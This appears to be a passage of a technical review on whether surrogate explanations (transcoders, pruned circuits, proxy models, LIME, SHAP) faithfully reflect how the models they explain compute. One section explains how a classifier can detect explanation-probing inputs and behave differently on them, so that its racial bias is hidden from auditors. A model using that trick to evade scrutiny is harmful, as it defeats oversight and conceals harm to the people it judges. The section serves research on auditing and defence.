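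One layer after the perturbation, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the size of the real response, a surrogate that predicted no change at all would score 1. For a given cosine similarity c, the smallest possible error is

1 − c² = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36

so almost all the error at this point comes from the direction of the predicted response and very little from its size. An appendix gives a range of 60–80% for the largest CLT's cosine similarity, depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation.

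The discrepancies then compound from layer to layer. The predicted direction of an effect gets worse gradually, but its predicted size can be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model does not recompute the denominators that the target uses to rescale its vectors. They conclude that the surrogate predicts effects reasonably well a few layers downstream and much less well many layers downstream. This seriously limits its use for predicting how changing an early feature would affect the model's answer, since that effect has to pass through all the remaining layers.

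Larger CLTs choose the same next token as the target more often, but they were slightly less mechanistically faithful in these tests. The loss in direction was small, while errors in magnitude grew faster with larger CLTs. For this model, a researcher who chose a CLT by its output agreement would therefore have picked one that was slightly worse at predicting interventions.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) clearly beat per-layer transcoders on next-token agreement and replacement scores, but the two had broadly similar cosine similarities under perturbation. Per-layer transcoders had lower error one layer after the perturbation, though the largest per-layer transcoders accumulated error slightly faster after that. Most of the CLTs' advantage is therefore absent from the perturbation results, which bear most directly on mechanism.

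### Crowded early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

The Boolean network study also included a test for skipped steps in real language models. If the training loss rewards features that start early and write to many layers, a CLT should have a disproportionate share of its active features in the first layers. The researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer, of which roughly 12 to 15 were active on average. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which were trained jointly in the same way, had similar numbers in every layer. The imbalance therefore seems to come from the CLT rather than from GPT-2's activations.

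They then built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B with existing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The prompts were memorised passages, handwritten examples and sentences from the web. With per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed a comparable amount to the most likely next token, whereas with the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers.

One would expect both results if CLTs skip steps, but also if they work as intended and merge information that recurs across layers into single early features. Counting features or adding up contributions cannot distinguish this merging from a shortcut that bypasses real computation.

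### Two accounts of a memorised licence

The two types of transcoder also produced different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT licence, a standard text attached to free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma has memorised it and predicts "sell" with near certainty.

In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features produce this prediction. One promotes every form of "sell", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the prediction combines general knowledge of grammar with recall of the particular word. The CLT's graph also has a feature for forms of "sell", but connects it mainly to features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active almost all the time, so the prediction looks like pure recall.

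When the researchers tested the verb-list features on new text, the features were active on 11 of 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Inhibiting the features made Gemma continue the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence the researchers had made up, it led to words such as "publishing" and "licensing". They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph.

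These experiments show that the features are not specific to the MIT licence, which counts against the CLT's account, but they are weaker evidence about how Gemma arrives at "sell". The features are close to the output and directly promote present-tense verbs, so inhibiting them was almost bound to make "sell" less likely. The researchers accept that Gemma may look the passage up, in which case the intermediate step is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. A better test would block the signal that one layer passes to a later one and check whether the prediction fails. The researchers recommend this test but don't report a result for Gemma, so the evidence that CLTs skip steps in real language models is still indirect.

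### Circuits made by pruning

Researchers can train a model to be easier to read, rather than fitting a readable surrogate to an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (a team unconnected with J-Miner) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

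One way to explain a behaviour is to prune the model. An algorithm learns which neurons and channels to keep, looking for the smallest set that still performs the task well when all the others are frozen at their average activations. The result is a surrogate made from the target's own parts. Circuits from weight-sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits from a dense model that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

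Gao and colleagues checked that each circuit could do its task alone and that deleting it from the full model severely impaired performance. A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a better test, because they could use its proposed mechanism to predict the model's behavior on inputs that had played no part in finding it. The circuit measures how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the tokens so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

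In 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Circuits were again smaller in weight-sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. The researcher then tested whether pruning would also find a circuit for a nonsense task. In the ordinary task, the model continues a sentence with "he" after a male name and "she" after a female one. The nonsense version required "is" and "when" respectively. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Pruning can evidently assemble a behaviour that the full model would not be expected to have. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, so a circuit's size gives some warning of this.

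Circuits for sensible tasks also worked differently from the full model. When the full model chose a pronoun, one attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned model, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens, and it succeeded only because the remaining nodes it copied from were active on names and almost inactive on other tokens. Other nodes took on new roles, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

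The most informative experiment used sentences such as "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it cannot have been relying on the second rule. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did the original task well enough. Many of them gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

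Normalisation causes part of the problem. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, and the last normalisation step then magnifies what remains, so a few nodes that push weakly towards the right answer can seem sufficient. When the researcher kept the scaling factors from the full model, the circuits had to be much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so this is not a complete fix. A commenter pointed out that, with many nodes to choose from, a pruning algorithm can also delete a set whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter proposed deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that a circuit can't pass the test because of one such set.

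Not all of these failures apply to the original work. The replication set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but the researcher now thinks that averages might have been more faithful. The criticism also concerns pruning and leaves open whether sparse training makes models more readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits, using models from both projects and an ordinary dense model as a control. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense model.

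Attribution graphs are also pruned, but not by searching for a set of nodes that gives the right answer. The researcher therefore expects them to be more faithful than these circuits, though this needs testing. The experiment with the two names would be a good model for that test.

Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results on using a weight-sparse model as a surrogate for an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' states before every attention and MLP layer. During training they run hybrids, which start in one model and cross a bridge into the other, and they penalise any change in the output. Avoiding the penalty would be harder if the sparse model skipped a step, because the dense model must be able to continue from the sparse model's state at any layer. The bridges are trained too, but they are simple, with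 a linear map in each direction and a rule that keeps only the largest values on the way into the sparse model.

### Models with random weights

The nonsense task tests whether a method finds a behaviour that is absent. A further test applies a method to a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models of many sizes and to versions of them with random weights. They compared reconstruction quality and automatic interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can describe what activates each feature. In many settings the scores for random models were similar to those for trained ones.

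A random network still gives each token its own vector, so an autoencoder may well find a feature that responds to one particular word. A description of that feature would be accurate, but the pattern would come from the text, not from anything the model had learned. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines as a routine check, along with measures of how abstract the features are.

Heap and colleagues' result on autoencoders undermines the argument that readable features must be the ones a model learned to compute with. It does not show that autoencoders are unfaithful, because a random network also has a mechanism, and a surrogate might describe it correctly. The same control is relevant to replacement models, because people often defend transcoders with the same two kinds of score.

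### Proxy models against a black-box surrogate

None of these experiments compares an architecture-mirroring surrogate with a black-box one. An older benchmark does. *CEBaB* (2022) tests whether an explanation can predict how a classifier's output would change if a restaurant review expressed a different opinion about the food, service, noise or ambiance. People edited 2,299 original reviews to change one opinion at a time, which brought the total to about 15,000 texts. For a classifier N, the true effect of an edit is

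effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

The explanation has to predict this from the original review and a description of the change, such as "food: positive to negative".

The black-box surrogate, the S-Learner, uses a separate language model to estimate the four opinions in a review and a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from them. To predict the effect of an edit, one changes an opinion by hand and recalculates the predicted output.

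*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) proposed a surrogate that starts as an exact copy of the classifier. Part of one hidden layer is reserved for each opinion in a review, such as the one about food. The surrogate is trained with interchange interventions, which run it on the original review but replace the "food" part with its value from another review that has the desired opinion about food. Training pushes the resulting output to match the classifier's output for the original review edited to express that opinion.

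The table shows the average distance between predicted and true effects, so lower is better. The last two columns come from control experiments. In one, Wu and colleagues left out the training with swapped values, and in the other they used the unmodified classifier as its own proxy.

| Classifier | S-Learner | Proxy model | Proxy without swap training | Classifier itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
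| RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LSTM | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The proxy model clearly beats the S-Learner, but copying the architecture does not explain its advantage. Without the swap training, a proxy with the same layers and starting weights does no better than a logistic regression on four opinions.

The last column shows that the classifier itself does very badly on this test, even though no surrogate could be closer to its mechanism. Nothing requires the classifier to store the opinion about food in the part of the layer that Wu and colleagues chose, so replacing that part has the wrong effect. The trained proxy does store it there. It predicts the classifier's behaviour well but organises the information differently, which means its hidden layer would mislead a reader who took it as a map of the classifier's.

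Wu and colleagues also trained a version that does not change hidden states. It adds to the review a special token that describes the edit, and learns to predict the classifier's output for the edited text. For BERT, both versions had an error of 0.45. Across the experiments, the hidden-state version was slightly better when the training pairs were only similar reviews, and slightly worse when people had written the edits. The gain over the S-Learner seems to come from training on the classifier's outputs for edited reviews, which both versions do.

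The S-Learner hardly improved when given the same extra reviews, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the training objective matters more than the data. They may be right, but the S-Learner is a logistic regression on four opinions, so it has little room to improve. The two surrogates also differ greatly in size, as SpArX and LIME do. A fairer comparison would use a network as large as the bigger surrogate but with a different architecture, trained on the same pairs.

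In another baseline, which needed no surrogate, GPT-3 wrote the edited review and Wu and colleagues ran the classifier on it. The errors were 0.48 for RoBERTa and 0.43 for GPT-2, both close to the proxy's, and 0.49 for the LSTM, which was lower than the proxy's. When people only want to know how a change in the text would affect the output, it is hard to do better than changing the text and running the target model on it.

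The hidden-state version does have the advantage of keeping each opinion in a known place, so one can trace which words affect the output through that place. The most important word for noise in one review was "loud", and for service the method picked out "friendly" and "waiter" but also, wrongly, "delicious". These results describe the proxy, and would describe the deployed model too if the proxy replaced the original classifier, as Wu and colleagues suggest because it is about as accurate.

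A later paper, *MCCE* (2024), proposes another concept-based method and uses the S-Learner and the input-only proxy, one from each family, as baselines. It describes the proxy as better than earlier approaches on CEBaB. All these scores measure predictions about edited text, not intermediate steps.

### Rules tied to places in the model

A rule extracted from inputs and outputs has no connection to the target's internals, but one can try to add a connection afterwards. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, do this with a method called MechaRule. It has four stages:

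1. Extract if-then rules that predict when the model succeeds at a task. A language model proposes the conditions, such as "the first number is divisible by 3".
2. Use each rule to divide the inputs into those it covers and those it does not, and shortlist places in the model that might matter for the difference.
3. Replace values at these places with their averages, first in large groups and then in smaller ones, to find single places where this changes many answers.
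4. For each such place, extract a new rule that predicts which answers will change.

A "place" here is one coordinate of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Sovrano and colleagues call it a neuron, but it is not one of the hidden neurons inside the MLP.

They tested three models with up to 7 billion parameters on arithmetic and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers, and found 1,749 influential coordinates. For 399 of these, the rule predicted which held-out answers would change, with a correlation of at least 0.70. These successful predictions about interventions on the target go beyond what an ordinary extracted rule offers.

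The controls help to show what the initial rules contribute. Each line of the table counts the coordinates whose final rule passed the same test:

| How the inputs were divided | Coordinates with a final rule | Passed on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| By extracted rules | 1,486 | 399 |
| By similarity of hidden states, without rules | 1,211 | 342 |
| By rules fitted to shuffled outcomes | 242 | 124 |

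Real rules clearly lead to more influential coordinates than fake ones. But grouping the inputs by their hidden states works nearly as well, so the rules add only a little to what the model's own states provide. Surprisingly, about half of the final rules passed after a fake division, compared with 27% after a real one. A sensible initial rule therefore helps find more influential coordinates, but it does not make the final rule for any given coordinate more reliable.

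Searching coordinates in groups takes much less computation than testing each one, but it misses some influential coordinates. Where Sovrano and colleagues could run the full search for comparison, MechaRule found 66% of the influential coordinates with about 2% of the computation. It found 97% of those with the strongest effects.

The coordinates reportedly account for 97.6–100% of correct arithmetic answers and successful jailbreaks. An answer or jailbreak counts if at least one coordinate alters it when changed on its own, so the figure rises as the list of coordinates gets longer. The list for GPT-J jailbreaks had 945 coordinates. GPT-J's figure for arithmetic was 100%, but this covers only the roughly 2% of problems it had solved to begin with.

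Sovrano and colleagues describe their evidence as showing necessity but not sufficiency, and a coordinate can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. In Qwen2-7B, replacing one coordinate in an early layer left almost no correct answers, whether or not the initial rule applied. That looks more like general damage than the removal of a particular arithmetic trick. Most of the coordinates listed for that model do seem specific to one task, though, since only 9 appeared on both the arithmetic list of 135 and the jailbreak list of 120.

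A final rule is also narrower than a mechanism. It describes when changing a certain coordinate makes the answer wrong, for example when the result is between 175 and 200, but not what the model computes with that coordinate or how later layers use it.

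## One language model as a stand-in for another

Intervening on a model requires its weights, which outsiders cannot get for closed models such as GPT-4o. They can instead study an open model as a surrogate and hope the findings carry over. The surrogate is another transformer, with attention heads, MLPs and a residual stream like the target's, but nobody has fitted these parts to the target.

Chlenski and colleagues tested this hope on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They ran five of the models themselves and could examine their internal states. They accessed the other six through APIs that return log-probabilities, and left out Claude and GPT-5 because their APIs do not.

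### What the models agree on

The main benchmark, BoolQ, has 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. Write ℓ for a model's log-odds of "true", z for its last internal vector, and v for the fixed direction that converts z into log-odds. Removing a sentence from the prompt changes z by Δz, so the sentence's attribution is

Δℓ = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

The attribution therefore depends on how large the internal response is and how well it lines up with v. The table gives the squared correlation between two models for each quantity, where 1 is a perfect linear match:

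| What the two models' values measure | Median on BoolQ |
|---|---|
| Log-odds (prediction agreement) | 0.718 |
| Effect of removing a sentence (attribution agreement) | 0.451 |
| Effect of removing a single word | 0.168 |
| Size of the internal response, ‖Δz‖ | 0.843 |
| Direction of the response, cos(Δz, v) | 0.201 |
| Attention to each sentence, averaged over heads and layers | 0.904 |
| One model's average attention against the other's attributions | 0.002 |

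The first three figures cover all 55 pairs of models. The next three cover the ten pairs of open models, and the last uses each open model's attention to predict the other models' attributions.

Attribution agreement was 0.451, which is too low for noise to explain, since variation between repeated runs of the same models would still allow 0.913 for the noisiest pair. Some of this agreement comes from the layout of the prompt, which contains instructions and the question as well as the passage. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled attributions among pieces with the same role and position, across prompts where the models had given the same answers, agreement was still 0.175. For passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.404 without shuffling and only 0.017 with it, so the models do respond to some of the same content.

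The other benchmarks were ANLI (judging whether one text implies another), WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two options) and RACE (answering reading exam questions). Across all settings, prediction agreement was higher than attribution agreement in 360 of 385 comparisons.

### The size and direction of internal responses

Two models can respond equally strongly to a missing sentence but change their answers in opposite ways. Suppose v has length 1 and points along the first coordinate. Responses of (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have length 5, but their attributions are 3 and −3. The medians of 0.843 for size and 0.201 for direction suggest that similar mismatches are common.

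The appendices show a smaller contrast. Much of the agreement on size arises because removing part of the instructions changes every model's internal state a great deal, whatever the passage is about. With passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.599 on size and 0.137 on direction.

Attributions can also agree despite low agreement on direction, and their agreement was 0.394 for the same pairs and sentences. This is probably because many sentences hardly affect the answer. The direction of a tiny response can vary almost at random, but such a response contributes little to the attribution.

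The size of an open model's response gives useful information about a closed model. For sentences in a passage, it accounted for 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, but it did not indicate whether a sentence made "true" more or less likely.

### Similar attention is weak evidence

The models agreed more on average attention than on any other measure in the table, but one model's average attention was almost no help in predicting another's attributions. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers agreed poorly with every other model's, attended to much the same text as the larger ones. A close match in attention is therefore weak evidence that two models use the text in the same way.

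Part of the problem is that attention weights are never negative, while attributions can be. Average attention accounts for 20% of the variation in the attributions' absolute values over all pieces of the prompt. On passage sentences it accounts for 14%, or 11% after a correction for sentence length.

Averaging over heads also discards information. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head its own weight:

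score of a sentence = Σ (weight of head × that head's attention to the sentence)

They fit the weights to the effects of removing random parts of many prompts. On new prompts, the scores predicted these effects about as well as a linear surrogate fitted separately to each prompt using many removals. The scores worked even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averages did badly.

Attention can therefore be quite informative about the model it comes from, once someone has calibrated it against that model's own responses. But two models with the same average attention may rely on different heads, so similar attention isn't good evidence about a second model.

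### How much of the agreement is just the answer

Prediction agreement is also less impressive than 0.718 suggests. Two competent models usually have positive log-odds when the right answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false", which is enough to produce a high correlation. Attributions get much less help from this because each one is a difference between two log-odds for the same question. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each answer class:

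| Questions included | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap between how well the models' answers agree and how well their attributions agree mostly closes within a class, and it reverses when both models are right. The reversal does not show that attributions agree more than answers do, because keeping only correct answers of one kind narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. The original gap is not good evidence that answers agree more than attributions, either. Attribution agreement is well below 1, which is better evidence that models often differ in what they rely on.

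Prediction agreement is still a good way to choose a surrogate, because pairs of models with higher prediction agreement nearly always had higher attribution agreement (rank correlation 0.94).

A surrogate chosen this way may not suit every kind of change. When Chlenski and colleagues replaced the instructions with alternatives on 400 ANLI questions, instead of deleting text, the resulting shifts in log-odds had an average agreement of only 0.092. Instructions optimised for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average, so an open model would be a poor choice for tuning instructions for a closed one.

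### Qwen as an explanation of GPT-4o

The results behind these averages vary widely from question to question. In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to find the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o. For each question, they first calculated Qwen's "support", the largest amount by which any one passage sentence favours Qwen's own answer. Calculating support requires no access to GPT-4o.

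On the third of questions with the highest support, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most important sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Chance would give 29% on the high-support questions, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question gave 63%. Simple word matching, without a language model, can therefore achieve much of Qwen's success on these questions, but not all of it.

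Five other models reached through interfaces gave similar results, matching Qwen's top sentence on 76–86% of the high-support questions. Those models matched one another on 78% of the same questions, so Qwen was about as close to them as they were to each other. Qwen's confidence did not predict when the top sentences would match.

High support works mainly for "true" answers, which a single sentence often states outright. A "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences cannot reveal. The method is also weak at explaining errors. On high-support questions that a target model got wrong, its top sentence matched Qwen's 66–80% of the time when Qwen gave the same wrong answer, but only 40–49% of the time when Qwen was right. Qwen is therefore little help in explaining why GPT-4o made a mistake that Qwen avoided.

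The result was much better for another pair of models. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) removed sentences from the contexts of HotpotQA questions and measured how much less likely Llama 70B's original answer became. Llama 8B's scores for that answer had a correlation of 0.94 with the larger model's, which is 0.88 when squared. On BoolQ, the median between Llama 8B and three larger Llamas was only 0.450, so being in the same family cannot fully explain the HotpotQA result. Clear evidence may also matter, because HotpotQA surrounds a few relevant sentences with many irrelevant ones, and any competent model should find the relevant ones important.

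### Cheap models for LIME and SHAP

The same idea can make black-box explanations affordable. LIME needs so many queries that explaining 50 prompts with GPT-4o can cost more than $100. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, run LIME or SHAP on a cheap model and use the result to explain the expensive one. They check the cheap model in two ways:

1. Once per task, they compute explanations from both models on up to 50 inputs. A statistical test has to show that the cheap model's explanations are at least 90% as faithful to the expensive model as its own are.
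2. For each new input, they check that both models give the same answer. If not, they pay to explain the expensive model directly.

Fidelity is the share of altered inputs on which the explanation predicts the expensive model's answer. On sentences from film reviews, LIME explanations of Qwen 2.5-7B had a fidelity of 89.6% to GPT-4o, compared with 91.7% for explanations of GPT-4o itself. On exam questions, the figures were 80.8% and 88.0%. Overall, the cheap explanations kept over 90% of the fidelity at 9.5% of the cost. The saving was smaller on the exam questions, where even explanations from the best cheap model cost about a fifth as much as those from the expensive one.

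The second check can make a large difference. On chemistry questions, Qwen 2.5-7B's explanations had a fidelity of 58.6% to GPT-4o over all questions and 73.4% where the two models gave the same answer. GPT-4o's own explanations reached 80.4%. Some of the increase from 58.6% to 73.4% may come from how fidelity is measured, because an explanation that always predicts the original answer scores well if GPT-4o still gives that answer to most altered versions of the question.

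Fidelity above 90% and attribution agreement of 0.451 are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a text has three sentences, a, b and c, each counting as 1 if present and 0 if deleted, and the two models have these log-odds:

target = 6a + 4b + 2c − 1

surrogate = 2a + 4b + 6c − 1

Both models answer "true" whenever at least one sentence is present, so they agree on all eight versions of the text. An explanation of the surrogate would predict all of the target's answers but rank the sentences in the opposite order.

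Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful. They removed the worked examples that the explanations ranked least important from GPT-4o's prompts, for as long as the model kept 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, random removal could cut 46% of the examples, removal guided by a cheap Qwen model's explanations 55%, and removal guided by GPT-4o's own explanations 60%. The paper describes Qwen's explanations as reaching 91.3% of the performance of GPT-4o's own, but by these averages they provide only about two-thirds of the improvement over random removal.

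Qwen's explanations worked better for finding examples added to mislead GPT-4o. Removing the examples they marked as harmful restored accuracy to 94.0%, 93.5% and 90.7% on three tasks, within one percentage point of the results with GPT-4o's own explanations.

### What the shared architecture contributes

These results suggest that two transformers giving the same answer often depend on the same parts of the text, especially when the evidence is concentrated in one place. A cheap or open model can therefore help find the inputs relevant to another model's answer, but this overlap does not make the two models' internal responses interchangeable.

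The results also provide little evidence that shared architecture explains the agreement. All the models are transformers, so the comparison lacks an equally capable model of another design. On BoolQ, attribution agreement was only slightly higher within families than between them (0.489 compared with 0.439), and models in a family tend to share training data as well as design. Qwen 2.5-14B matched Llama 3.1-70B's top sentence on 86% of Qwen's high-support questions, while the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B matched it on 82% of its own high-support questions. Ability at the task may well matter more than similar architecture.

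None of this counts against replacement models or other surrogates that researchers train on a target's internal values. Chlenski and colleagues compared separately trained models, in which no head or layer was meant to correspond to one in the other model. They use "mechanistic fidelity" to mean similar internal responses to a changed prompt, but a test of mechanistic faithfulness requires making matching changes inside two models, which they did not do. Their attention result is still a useful baseline. If separately trained models reach 0.904, similar attention in a trained surrogate means little unless the surrogate scores higher than an unrelated transformer.

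Distilled language models are an intermediate case, because they learn from a larger model's outputs. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with its distilled version, DistilGPT-2. Their attention patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.894 when heads were paired by relative depth, but 0.631 when layers were paired by number. Distillation can still lose particular functions. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) examines how a teacher and its student continue sequences of numerals. Both had heads that carry information about the numerals to the last token, but one teacher head also had a behavior that the corresponding student head lacked.

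*Circuit Distillation* (2025) instead trains a student's heads to match particular heads in the teacher, and its evaluation comes much closer to testing a claim about mechanism. It intervenes on the trained student's heads and checks whether the most important ones are those paired with the teacher's circuit. It also compares the student's heads with teacher heads they were not paired with, to control for similarity that any two heads would have.

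## Tests on inputs unlike those used to fit the surrogate

A surrogate can match its target by relying on features that merely happen to occur together in the data used to fit it. New kinds of input can separate those features, and the surrogate's outputs may then differ from the target's. Comparing outputs on such inputs is a convenient way to test whether the surrogate works the way its target does, because it requires no access to the target's internal values.

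Suppose a target's hidden state is the vector (10a, b), where a and b are each 1 or −1, and the target outputs b. In the data used to build the surrogate, a and b are always equal. A researcher simplifies the hidden state by keeping only the direction in which it varies most, which is (10, 1). The surrogate then outputs

(100a + b) / 101

When a = b, as in the familiar data, the surrogate outputs exactly b and so matches the target. On a new input with a = 1 and b = −1, the target outputs −1 and the surrogate outputs 0.98. The surrogate has the target's layout, but nearly all of its answer comes from a, which the target ignores.

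Trained networks can diverge just as sharply. The online post *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in-distribution failure in toy transformer* compares two small transformers that predict sequences of letters. They had similar losses on the test set, 1.24 and 1.40, but their losses on one kind of artificial sequence were 0.73 and 6.42. The model with the lower loss on that kind of sequence mostly copied the letter five places back.

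Agreement on new inputs is still weaker than a shared mechanism, since two different methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers.

### Simplified transformers on brackets and code

In an early test of this kind, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*) trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing nesting depths.

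They simplified only this head and left the rest of the model unchanged. One version projected the head's queries and keys onto a few main directions, and another replaced each query or key with the nearest of a few cluster centres. They computed the directions and centres from 1,000 training sequences.

A surrogate that kept four of the original 32 dimensions matched nearly 100% of the target's predictions on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the target was still almost perfect, but the surrogate often gave different answers. Both had trouble when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, and the target's accuracy fell to about 75%. At depths 11 and 12, a surrogate with eight dimensions failed in cases that the target got right.

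Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer differences between depths. The surrogates' errors fit this explanation, because when the surrogates attended to the wrong bracket, it tended to be an even number of levels away from the right one. Coarse information could be enough for familiar patterns but not for new ones.

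A third simplification, which used no data, made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token. It matched the target well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A user who relied on it would have expected the target to succeed in some cases that the target got wrong.

They also trained four-layer models on Java functions and simplified one head at a time. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gaps appeared when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that seems to copy earlier text reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the new languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

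These were small models and crude simplifications, and fitting them to more varied data might have closed some of the gaps. Transcoders learn from much broader text, but they also minimise squared error. Omitting a weak signal adds little to that error even if the target depends on the signal, so the problem in the example with a and b could occur in a transcoder too.

### Hiding a biased classifier from LIME

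LIME has the reverse problem, because it learns from artificial inputs and people use it to explain real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. Let f be a biased classifier and ψ a harmless one. The developer deploys

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

In the experiment on the COMPAS data, f used only race, while ψ used only a made-up feature unrelated to race. A third classifier, trained to recognise LIME's artificial inputs, determined which of the two produced the output.

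On held-out defendants, the disguised classifier always gave the same predictions as f, but LIME ranked the made-up feature first for all of them. For one defendant, the coefficient of race went from −0.42 to 0. Changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood did not prevent the deception. The attack needs a fairly good detector, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above about 0.8.

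SHAP was harder to fool. A version of the attack designed for it removed race as the top-ranked feature for 84% of defendants, and the disguised classifier matched f on only 91% of defendants. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so running both methods offers some protection against a developer who prepared for only one. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against these attacks.

A decision tree distilled from the classifier's answers about real defendants would probably have exposed the bias, because the classifier uses race for all of them. The weakness comes from the artificial inputs, so it does not affect every black-box surrogate.

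### Sentences with missing words

Slack and colleagues used only tabular data, but the same trick should work on text, because deleting words often leaves unnatural sentences. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A language model could easily learn to recognise such text and behave differently on it.

The problem can arise even when the developer is honest. A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond unpredictably to sentences with missing words, and LIME fits its surrogate to those responses. Mihaila and colleagues therefore keep the selected words and have Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps with fluent text. They aim for 20 samples per input, half preserving the classifier's label and half reversing it.

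They tested this on 150 texts by checking whether each method ranked the words that people had marked as important above other words. A random ranking would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.681 on film reviews, 34% higher than LIME, and 0.598 on ungrammatical sentences, 135% higher, which implies that LIME scored about 0.25 on those sentences. Noisy responses to broken text would give a score near 0.5, so the lower score suggests that LIME's weights often had the wrong sign.

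These scores measure agreement with people's reasons, which may differ from the classifier's reasons. Filling the gaps also changes what a coefficient means, because the coefficient for "bad" depends on which words Claude chose to replace it. In half the samples, Claude chose them to reverse the label.

The LAMP experiments come closer to testing faithfulness. Chen and colleagues fitted LIME and SHAP to texts with roughly 10–30% of the words missing, then tested them on fluent rewritten texts. SHAP still did well on film reviews, so fitting to texts with missing words can't fully explain LIME's large errors.

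Another test is to change an input's wording slightly. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) describes earlier work in which such changes altered LIME's explanations of text classifiers. It adds that this work may have underestimated LIME's stability, because LIME's random sampling can change an explanation even when the text stays the same. Repeating LIME on the original text first would show how much its explanations vary from sampling alone.

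### Transcoders on fine-tuned models and new text

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training data could still compute a different function from the target and fail on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that training it on broad data and requiring it to match every layer will make this less likely.

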